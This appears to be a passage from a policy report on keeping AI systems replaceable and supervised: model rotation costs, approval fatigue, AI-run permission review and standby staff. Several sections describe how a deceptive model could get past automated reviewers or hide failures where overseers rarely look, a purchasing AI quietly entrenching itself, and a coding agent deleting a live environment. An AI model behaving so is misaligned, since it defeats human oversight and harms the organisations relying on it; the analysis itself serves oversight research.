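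Most applications needed little new code to switch models. The typical change added 6 lines to an application that only sent prompts to a model, 63 to one in which the model used tools, and 155 to one that searched stored documents. Applications built on a specially trained version of a model needed 693 lines, because that training did not carry over to the replacement. A company that has adapted a model more to its own work therefore has more to redo when it switches.

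The timing was much worse. Kim estimates that 82 per cent of the changes came after the old model had been switched off. Not all of these applications were in active use, but some had been failing for weeks without anyone noticing. One that was supposed to identify dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 11 per cent of the changes added a test or similar check, so many developers may not have known whether the new model worked as well as the old one.

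Setting a firm date well in advance seems to help projects move on time. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close one of its services, only 13 per cent of projects moved after the deadline. For Anthropic's models, with notice periods of 60 to 114 days, 89 per cent did. Google postponed the retirement of one model, and developers did not hurry before either the old date or the new one. Leaving the OpenAI service required more rewriting, which may have encouraged planning. Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument that department heads prepare for a replacement only if they believe nobody will postpone it.

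Commercial users do more testing. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million conversations a month. They say such replacements have been necessary about once a year. They compared eleven possible replacements with the old model, and three people graded 146 answers by hand to check whether automatic scoring was reliable.

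Verint moved from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku mainly to Qwen3-32B, which cost less and gave more correct answers. The estimated improvement on the company's own test questions was about 10 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from 4 to 16. The old prompt also worked surprisingly well with new models, and rewriting it for one of them did not clearly improve results. This is only one company's account, and the service had little accumulated knowledge to lose because it answers questions from documents supplied to it.

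Practice can also make replacement faster. At the software company Tursio, the first effort to move prompts to a new model took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). A set procedure, with tests that identify which prompts no longer work, reduced this to a couple of weeks.

All this weakens the argument that competition will eliminate rotation. If a careless rival also has to change models every year, the manufacturer's only disadvantage is the extra cost of doing so more thoroughly. In the two-firm example, that reduces c, the amount a firm saves by dropping the safeguard. But the rival can keep its database and choose the easiest replacement. If the manufacturer took the same shortcuts, its own rotation could become hollow compliance.

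### How often a company can afford to rotate

The expense of rotation depends heavily on how often it happens. Suppose an AI system saves an office 100 hours of work a month. After each replacement, the new system makes more mistakes and needs more help, so the office loses 50 of those hours in the first month, 25 in the second and 10 in the third. Each change then costs 85 hours. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

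share of savings lost = hours lost per change / (hours saved per month × months between changes)

With yearly rotation, the office loses 85 of 1,200 hours, or 7 per cent. With quarterly rotation, it loses 340, or 28 per cent.

| Time between changes | Hours lost per year | Share of savings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 42.5 | 3.5% |
| One year | 85 | 7% |
| Six months | 170 | 14% |
| Three months | 340 | 28% |
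| One month | 600 | 50% |

The formula doesn't apply to monthly rotation, because each system leaves before it has finished learning. The office then loses 50 hours every month.

Testing adds to these losses. If staff spend 60 hours choosing and checking each new system, yearly rotation uses up 12 per cent of the savings and quarterly rotation uses up 48 per cent. A company that can reuse its tests, as Tursio did, has more to gain from rotating often than one that has to create new tests each time.

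Improvements in AI can offset the loss. If the new system saves 108 hours a month once it has settled in, the office makes up the original 85-hour loss within a year. But a rival without a rotation rule can install the same improvement whenever it chooses. The rotation schedule itself loses the office time mainly when the available replacement is no better than the current system. Such years may become more common if AI progress slows.

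Many companies could probably afford to lose 7 per cent of what an AI system saves them, since the system would still be well worth having. Few would accept losing 28 per cent unless a law required it or the danger was obvious. This is a reason to expect slow rotation to survive more easily than fast rotation, as it has in auditing.

### When the memory carries the influence

The manufacturer could reduce the loss by giving each new purchasing system the old one's records. But any bias in those records would carry over to the new system, which could then make the same choices as the old one without having dealt with any suppliers itself.

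A simple model shows how serious this could be. Suppose a system's hold on the company grows by one unit a month, and a share p of that hold survives each replacement. If the company replaces the system every T months, the hold just before each replacement eventually settles at

T / (1 − p)

With yearly rotation, the hold never exceeds 12 units if no influence survives each replacement. If half survives, the hold rises towards 24. If 90 per cent survives, it rises towards 120, as much as one system would gain in ten uninterrupted years, so scheduled replacement would give the company little protection.

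If knowledge and influence are inseparable, records that preserve half of one also preserve half of the other. Passing on those records cuts the hours lost to each change from 85 to 42.5, so yearly rotation uses up 3.5 per cent of the savings. Replacing the system every two years and starting with an empty memory would use up the same share, and both approaches would allow a hold of 24 units. In this model, passing on memory has the same effect as rotating less often. It helps only if the company can pass on a larger share of the knowledge than of the influence.

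One approach to try is to let people decide what information the new system gets from the old one. Before each replacement, the old system could draft a handover note, and the standby buyers could check it against invoices and contracts. They would keep facts they can verify, such as prices, delivery dates and contract end dates, and remove rankings and recommendations. The new system would then rank the suppliers itself, and the buyers could investigate any sharp differences between its choices and the old system's.

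Suppose such a note preserves 60 per cent of the knowledge and 20 per cent of the influence, and takes 20 hours to check. Each change then takes up 54 hours, 34 in lost savings and 20 in checking, or 4.5 per cent of a year's savings. The hold settles at 15 units. If each replacement started with an empty memory, the company could keep the yearly loss this low only by rotating about every 19 months, and the hold would rise to 19 units. The note is therefore a modest improvement, and it stops being worthwhile if checking takes more than 34 hours.

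In *AdMem*, keeping every apparent success made the agent worse, which gives some reason to think that a short note could preserve much of what is useful. But the experiments on memory measured how well agents completed tasks, not whether a new agent inherited the old one's preferences. Nobody can reliably estimate the two percentages until someone tests this. A company could begin by planting a harmless preference in one system's records, such as for a particular delivery firm, and checking how often its successor chose that firm.

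Checking also catches false statements more reliably than omissions. A buyer can compare a recorded price with an invoice, but may not realise that the old system never requested a quote from a cheaper supplier. The buyer could ring a few suppliers that had lost business, but would need to know the market well enough to choose them.

Replacing a system with a closely related one causes a similar problem, even if the company erases the records. Kim found that only 8 per cent of the projects that named a new model switched to another supplier, and most of the rest moved to the old supplier's recommended successor. Two versions of the same model may have learned similar preferences in training, so the new one may approve the old one's choices for the same reasons the old one made them. The new version is like a new partner from the same audit firm, although the Chinese evidence suggests that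 even such a partner can find errors.

Verint's experience shows that changing suppliers is not always harder. Changing suppliers also gives the manufacturer a better chance of finding mistakes that one family of models tends to share. But *Memp* shows that records can help a model from a different company, so they might also carry the old model's influence to its replacement. A thorough replacement would both change the supplier and restrict the records. This would probably cost the most, so the manufacturer might reserve it for every third or fourth change.

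Even then, the warehouse software and the shortage of buyers would preserve some of the old system's hold. If they preserve 30 per cent of it, the hold would rise to about 17 units instead of 12, even with a yearly change to a system that starts with an empty memory. To reduce it further, the manufacturer would have to change the warehouse software and hire buyers.

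## Whether limits on AI authority survive the demand for speed

Rotation burdens the manufacturer once a year, but an authority cap does so every time an order waits for a signature. The demand for speed should therefore weaken caps first.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that programming accounted for nearly half of the actions AI agents took through the company's interface for developers. This evidence concerns limits on AI systems themselves, unlike the history of auditing. But programmers can often undo a mistake more easily than a purchasing department can get out of a signed contract, so looser limits are less risky in programming.

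### How a cap works in an AI agent

The simplest cap is a permission prompt. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and the software around it holds the action until the user approves it. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, asks less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. By default, Codex can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run commands there, but it has to ask before doing anything else, including connecting to the internet (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Users can also write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt.

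A spending limit restricts how much money an AI system can spend, rather than which kinds of action it can take. It has to cover total spending as well as single orders, because a system limited to $50,000 per order could still spend $60,000 by placing two orders for $30,000 each.

With human sign-off, the agent finishes its work, but the work takes effect only after a person accepts it. Programmers do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before anyone merges them into the shared code.

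Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing system makes 200 requests a day, counting orders, payments and changes to supplier records, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 6.7 hours, most of one employee's day. If the cap requires a person to check only 5 per cent of requests, checking takes 20 minutes.

The cheaper cap may protect the company almost as well, or hardly at all, depending on whether harmful requests tend to be large. If one request in 1,000 is seriously harmful, the company faces 50 harmful requests in a year of 250 working days. If 40 of them are among the largest orders, a cap based on value sends those 40 to a person. If harmful requests are no larger than the rest, the person sees only two or three of the 50.

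A company can also end up with a much weaker cap if it gives the system more work without hiring more reviewers. If the system grows to 2,000 requests a day, sending 5 per cent of them to a person takes 200 minutes of review. To get back to 20 minutes, the company would have to send only one request in 200.

Waiting for approval can delay work more than the check itself. An agent that asks for permission at seven in the evening may do nothing until morning, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the default limits often make long background tasks impossible.

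### What users do with permission prompts

People who use Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, give it more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users changed how they supervised the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

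The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted, but many of those turns may have needed no correction. The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code asked about every action unless users changed the settings, so some may have been changing them to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been keener on automation from the start.

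Later figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), are less reassuring. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. Nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

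Some of these rules loosen the cap far more than they appear to. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Because an agent can write any program in Python, this rule lets it do almost anything. One user had given standing approval to a command that starts another Codex agent with its restrictions turned off.

Most requests are probably safe, so an approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5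 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, if reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of serious mistakes instead of 80, the manufacturer's cap would rise from $5,000 to about $29,000 under the earlier formula, even though the purchasing system had not improved.

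People pay more attention to some questions than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. This suggests that a company could get better decisions by asking its approvers fewer questions, each about something they care about, although plans may also give users more to disagree with.

### Why approval becomes a formality

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to oversee the agent while also getting a job done. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and to judge each request for approval, users have to remember what came before and foresee what will follow. They start approving requests by habit, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts,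 such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do.

These shortcuts save time, but they leave the user knowing less about the work. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not observed, in which poor supervision by users makes AI systems harder to supervise. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may favour agents that write such summaries, leaving users with even less information for judging the work. An agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could hide its failures there.

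Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work is going on. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to form good habits. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection some support, though nobody knows whether those users interrupt at the right moments.

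Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who expect better explanations and records to solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. Explanations and records also can't make an exhausted approver less tired or supply expertise the approver lacks.

The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human aims that they won't need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences relies on ratings from the same tired people.

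Their remedies include having approvers record their own decision before they see the agent's, letting them review related actions together, and planting errors to test whether they notice. An approver should also not benefit from the approval. Several of these measures would slow work down further, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. A company that loosened its cap to save time would therefore be reluctant to adopt these measures.

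The paper is an argument that draws on other people's research, some of which relies on users' self-reports. Anthropic's experiment supports the paper's claim about fatigue within a session, but it did not test whether approving requests for months worsens people's judgement.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracks human sign-off at a mid-sized software company under pressure to work faster. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. They had a year to do it and no limit on what they could spend on AI tools.

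The researchers (He and colleagues) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing these developers with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that growth may have had other causes, and the main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. The researchers are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase.

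Human review did not keep pace with the total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while about half still received an approval with no comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

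The amount of careful review rose even though its share fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. If the percentages apply to the same periods, people commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The limit weakened mainly because the company produced far more code than reviewers could read. Late in the study, the company also began allowing some changes with AI review and automatic approval.

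He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature. AI review may have worked well, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

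A shortage of time explains the decline in review better than growing trust in AI does. Growing trust should have led reviewers to skip AI-written changes more often than others, but He and colleagues found no such difference after the target was in place, comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes also attracted about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. The comparison is imperfect because the company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and by the end about nine in ten carried the label.

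This company may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People continued to review about 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had such agents, so some of them already worked with little review.

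### When another AI gives the approval

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to approval fatigue by giving most of the approving to AI. In OpenAI's Auto-review, introduced in April 2026, a second agent decides whether Codex may leave its sandbox. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues base on use inside OpenAI, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted a person. The second agent approves 713 of these and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer way to proceed in four of the refused cases and asks the user about the other three. By the time of the announcement, Auto-review was already used for most of the Codex desktop app's work inside OpenAI.

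In August 2026, Anthropic began using a similar system, called auto mode, by default in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. Claude Code goes back to requiring human approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

Auto mode probably reduces accidents. Anthropic reports that it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers blocked 13.6 per cent. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were a weak standard to beat. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 12 per cent of artificial attacks designed to get past it, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

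These systems are less suited to catching an AI that accumulates influence, because they look for actions that would do serious or irreversible harm. If the manufacturer's purchasing system gradually favours suppliers whose software works only with its own, each order looks ordinary and an AI reviewer has no reason to block it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since the model could make a request look harmless or act on those aims inside the sandbox.

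A person who approves 97 per cent of requests would probably miss the pattern too. But with an AI checker, the company would depend on two AI systems instead of one, and they might share the same blind spots if it bought both from the same supplier. It could let AI check routine orders and keep human approval for requests that extend the purchasing system's reach, such as adding a supplier, changing a data format or asking for new permissions. Checking ten of these a day would take 20 minutes, the same as checking the 5 per cent of requests that the cap covers. A person would then review the decisions that matter most for whether the system accumulates influence, but someone would still need to check periodically where the money went to catch the gradual shift towards favoured suppliers.

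### Limits that companies tightened after an outage

Companies also tighten limits, usually after something goes wrong. After a coding agent at Amazon Web Services deleted a live environment in December 2025, Amazon began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. It blamed badly configured access controls, not AI. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that there had been two such outages, both "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second one affected its cloud service.

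In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website failed several times in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour failure that prevented customers from paying or seeing prices. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites internal documents obtained by the Financial Times.

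Amazon disputes much of this. The company acknowledges that an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool in one incident, but says the other failures had nothing to do with AI. Fortune (2026) cites a report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was gone before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. If the reports are right, a large company under intense pressure to automate was willing to slow its engineers down, though the episode reveals little about AI if Amazon's account is correct.

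The tighter limits may have been temporary. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a programme of human and procedural checks that would have run until about June 2026. It also reports that Amazon disputes that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. Accounts from the start of the programme cannot show which checks outlasted it. OpenAI still described stricter requirements seven weeks after it resumed training. Neither case shows whether a tighter limit lasts through a year without incidents.

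### Competition, convenience or trust

People loosen limits on AI authority for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If competition is responsible, limits would weaken most where rivals move fastest. If people only want to avoid a tedious task, they would loosen limits even when no customer is at stake. If they have good reason to trust the system, they would give it more authority as its record improves and take some back when it fails.

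The evidence most clearly supports convenience as the reason people skip checks on AI. Most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command even though they had no rivals. Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, often have no customers to lose either. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no comment or review from anyone else.

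Trust may explain some of the change. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But harder tasks do not always get more supervision. Among customers building their own agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is less practical in a long task, and that experienced users may take on more of the difficult work. Neither reason means that complex work is safer to leave unsupervised.

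Competition is the hardest of the three to find in these figures. The company that He and colleagues studied was under pressure from its own management, and they did not measure what its rivals were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do compete, introduced automated approval within four months of each other, and Anthropic advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. That looks like competition over speed, but both companies also had evidence that people were approving requests without thinking, and this would have been a good reason to change the system even without a competitor.

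The causes can also work together. A buyer who has to meet a quota will find each prompt more irritating, and a year without a serious mistake will make it seem safe to click. The buyer would say they clicked for convenience, even though competition may have produced the quota. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that checking takes time, "and time is what the race does not allow", and propose that AI developers publish how long they take to build and to check each system. These figures would show when checking had fallen behind, but they wouldn't explain the cause.

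An experiment could separate some of these causes. The manufacturer could plant faulty orders in every approver's queue, remove the quota for half of them, and compare how many faults each group caught over three months. If the group without a quota did much better, pressure for output would be the main problem, and fixing it alone would be expensive for a company whose rivals kept their quotas. If both groups approved nearly everything, the manufacturer could improve its cap by asking approvers fewer and better questions, without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals.

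## Whether organisations keep people who can take over

An organisation can have its approvers start reading requests again at short notice, but it can't rely on a buyer who left two years ago to place next week's orders. Except in industries where the law sets minimum staffing levels, each organisation decides whether to keep people who could take over from an AI system. Keeping them is like buying insurance, because the organisation pays every year for protection it seldom uses.

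### Standby staff as insurance

Suppose a company processes payments for shops and has delegated the work to an AI system. A standby team costs it $600,000 a year. The system is out of action for an average of one day every five years. Each day without payments costs the company $2 million and its customers another $2 million.

If the team can take over completely, it saves the company 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000 a year. That is $200,000 less than the team's pay, so the company cuts the team. But the team was also saving the customers $400,000 a year, so the cut leaves the company and its customers together $200,000 a year worse off.

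This calculation doesn't include a rival. The company cuts the team because it bears only half the damage from outages. It would keep the team if it bore more than three quarters of the damage, or if outages averaged more than 0.3 days a year. But if a better system halves outages to 0.1 days a year, the total benefit of keeping the team falls to $400,000, and even a company that cared about its customers as much as itself would not keep the team just to handle outages.

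Customers could change the decision by demanding compensation. If the company had to repay half of their losses, each day's outage would cost it $3 million, and keeping the team would save just enough to cover its cost. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, studies promises to compensate clients in professions such as radiology and auditing. A firm whose staff still catch the AI's mistakes expects to pay damages less often, so it can afford to promise more than one whose staff don't. Clients can then treat the promise as a sign that staff have kept their skills, but only up to the amount they could collect.

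Liability insurance raises that amount, but it also moves part of the loss to the insurer. In Bauer's model, extra cover makes the promise a better guide to skill only if the insurer inspects the firm, for example by auditing its training logs, emergency drills and staff rosters. If the insurer charges every firm in a profession the same premium without inspecting them, skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones and have less reason to preserve their skill. These results are theoretical, and the insurance market is still unsettled. Bauer notes that insurers began offering large AI liability policies in 2025 and 2026, while standard business policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

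### Companies that hired people back

Several companies have restored human jobs after disappointing results from AI. Ford is the best-documented case, though headlines in June 2026 about 350 rehired engineers simplified what happened. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes about 350 experienced engineers who joined over three years, including former employees and specialists from Ford's suppliers. Ford's statement, quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, says the company added them "through internal promotions or new talent", so some already worked at Ford and others never had.

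Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said managers had mistakenly believed that feeding the company's design requirements into AI would produce a high-quality product. Ford had also failed to preserve what its experienced engineers knew before many of them left, which limited the problems its AI tools could detect. The rehired engineers now lead mandatory quality reviews, train younger colleagues and help retrain the AI. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ford then topped JD Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years. The engineers may deserve only part of the credit, since Ford also reorganised its engineering and added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests.

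The other cases are less well documented. According to the Czech financial site Patria.cz, which cites CNBC, Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced about 40 customer service workers with a voice AI system in 2025. The system could not handle every type of request, and the bank restored some of the jobs. The Swedish payments company Klarna dismissed many customer service staff, relied on chatbots, and then had to start hiring again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company had cut costs too far, according to the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua, which gives no staff numbers.

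Meta reversed course at an earlier stage. TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans*, an opinion article about a Reuters investigation, says the company cancelled layoffs and undid part of a reorganisation built around AI agents. Its infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems, and employees had protested. Meta disputes the report that it planned to lay off 60 per cent of its workforce.

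Surveys suggest that such regrets are common, but the evidence is weak. Patria.cz reports a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, in which nearly four in ten business leaders had cut staff because of AI. Of those, 55 per cent said some of the decisions were wrong. The recruitment agency Robert Half also reports that employers are reopening posts they had closed. Both companies benefit when employers reconsider their staffing, and a manager who regrets a cut may not have reversed it.

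These cases show that managers will pay for people when AI does a job badly and the results are visible, but not what managers will do when AI does the job well, which is when an organisation is most likely to become dependent on it. Ford, Klarna and the bank wanted people for everyday work, not as standby staff for an outage. Rosenholtz argues that Ford's engineers are training their own replacements, in which case their jobs are safe only until the AI has learned enough from them.

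IBM comes closer to planning ahead. AI handled 94 per cent of its personnel processes but struggled with the rest, which called for human judgement. The company announced plans to triple its hiring of junior staff in the United States, and its head of personnel asked what would happen in three to five years if IBM stopped investing in them. But this has more to do with the supply of future experts than with the ability to work without AI.

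Rehiring also depends on finding people who still know the work. Ford could recruit from its former staff and its suppliers because the industry had not relied on AI for long. If every carmaker had made the same cuts ten years earlier, Ford would have had far fewer people to recruit. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human ability to return once they remove an AI system, but then find that they lack skilled staff and that nobody remembers the unwritten parts of the job.

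### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 Pacific time. It fixed the problem about half an hour later, but more errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

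Such outages are common, but as Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway*, it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. SpaceXAI apologised to other companies that use its computing centre, which raised the possibility of a shared cause, though nobody has confirmed one.

There is little evidence about how organisations that depend on AI coped with the outage. The Greek site Newsbeast, in *Παγκόσμιο blackout στις πλατφόρμες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, reports that programming tools built on these companies' models, such as Cursor, failed too. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says organisations that rely heavily on AI have few ways to keep working when a service fails. He suggests arranging to switch between models, although a conversation in progress cannot simply move to another one.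 Neither article describes a company whose staff took over by hand. Most offices could wait two or three hours, so the morning's outage was a poor test of whether they could manage for a week.

For the payments company, a second AI supplier looks like a much cheaper backup than a standby team. If each supplier is down for 0.2 days a year and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about nine seconds a year. If one outage in ten affects both, that rises to about 29 minutes. A standby team that covered those 29 minutes would save the company and its customers a combined total of only $80,000 a year.

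Outages are therefore a weak reason to keep people if another AI system can take over. A better reason is that the directors may come to suspect a smoothly running system of steering work towards favoured partners, and want to withdraw it. They could replace it with a second supplier's system, but they would need people who understood the work to judge whether the new system was making better choices or repeating the old ones.

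### Why a salary does not preserve a skill

A standby team can fail even if the company keeps paying it. Bainbridge's irony of automation applies to the manufacturer's standby buyers, who would have to take over once something had gone wrong, without having negotiated a price for months.

The closest measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, before and after their clinics introduced AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that this observational study cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions.

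Research on pilots suggests which skills fade first, though it concerns older kinds of automation. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study in which pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the mental skills that manual flying requires. In another study, of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. A buyer might likewise remember how to complete an order form but lose the ability to tell whether a quotation is reasonable, and long experience might not make up for a lack of recent practice.

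More reliable AI can make skill harder to preserve. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that chooses how much of its work to route through a person as well as the AI. The person's skill stays level if that share is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill fades, and φ is how fast people learn by staying involved. In one illustration, where γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, the person must stay involved in 57 per cent of the work if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, and in 92 per cent if it fails only 5 per cent of the time. The share rises because people in the model learn partly by handling the AI's failures, and a reliable AI gives them few to handle. Drills could supply some of the missing practice, so the formula may exaggerate how much real work a company would have to give back to people.

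Gan and Gan reach a related conclusion by simulating organisations where people check work for errors with the help of an automated checker. Each organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows the share of errors each organisation catches.

| Automated checker | While the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
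|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice, and its staff catch barely a fifth of errors when the checker fails. It foresaw this loss of skill and accepted it because the checker's benefits outweigh the losses from occasional failures. Staff regain most of the lost skill within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once. An organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm lets its staff lose more skill. With the intermediate checker, they catch 23 per cent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50.

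These results complicate the prediction that organisations will keep the safeguards worth their cost. A well-run organisation might correctly decide that human skill is worth little for ordinary failures. But neither model includes an AI system that gains influence because nobody can replace it, which is the danger fallback staffing is meant to prevent.

### What an unused skill is worth

A skill that nobody uses this year may still be valuable if it keeps a choice open. Economists call this option value. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, argues that a retained skill is worth more when it is expensive to reacquire, hard to substitute, or especially useful when the AI fails or conditions change. Uncertainty about the future gives a skill option value only if the skill lets the organisation respond usefully to what happens.

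The payments company can add option value to its earlier calculation. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that its directors will find a good reason to withdraw the AI system. They can do so immediately if they have a standby team, but otherwise they must keep the system for another year while they hire and train people, which costs the company $10 million. The option to withdraw immediately is worth 2 per cent of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. Together with the $400,000 the company saves in outages, that exactly covers the team's pay. If a second AI supplier already protects the company from most outages, the yearly chance of needing to withdraw both systems would have to be nearly 6 per cent to justify the team's pay.

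The directors cannot look up this probability, and they will be tempted to lower their estimate after each year without an incident, even if the system is entrenching itself.

Gan and Gan show why promising to retrain people when the need arises is not a substitute for keeping people who are already skilled, even if organisations hope to avoid the expense. In their example, skill fades by 10 per cent each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts with exactly the ability it needs falls to 90 per cent of that level after one period and 73 per cent after three. To avoid falling below the minimum before the training takes effect, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the ability it needs. A team that keeps its skill by doing the work itself during the emergency would need a smaller margin.

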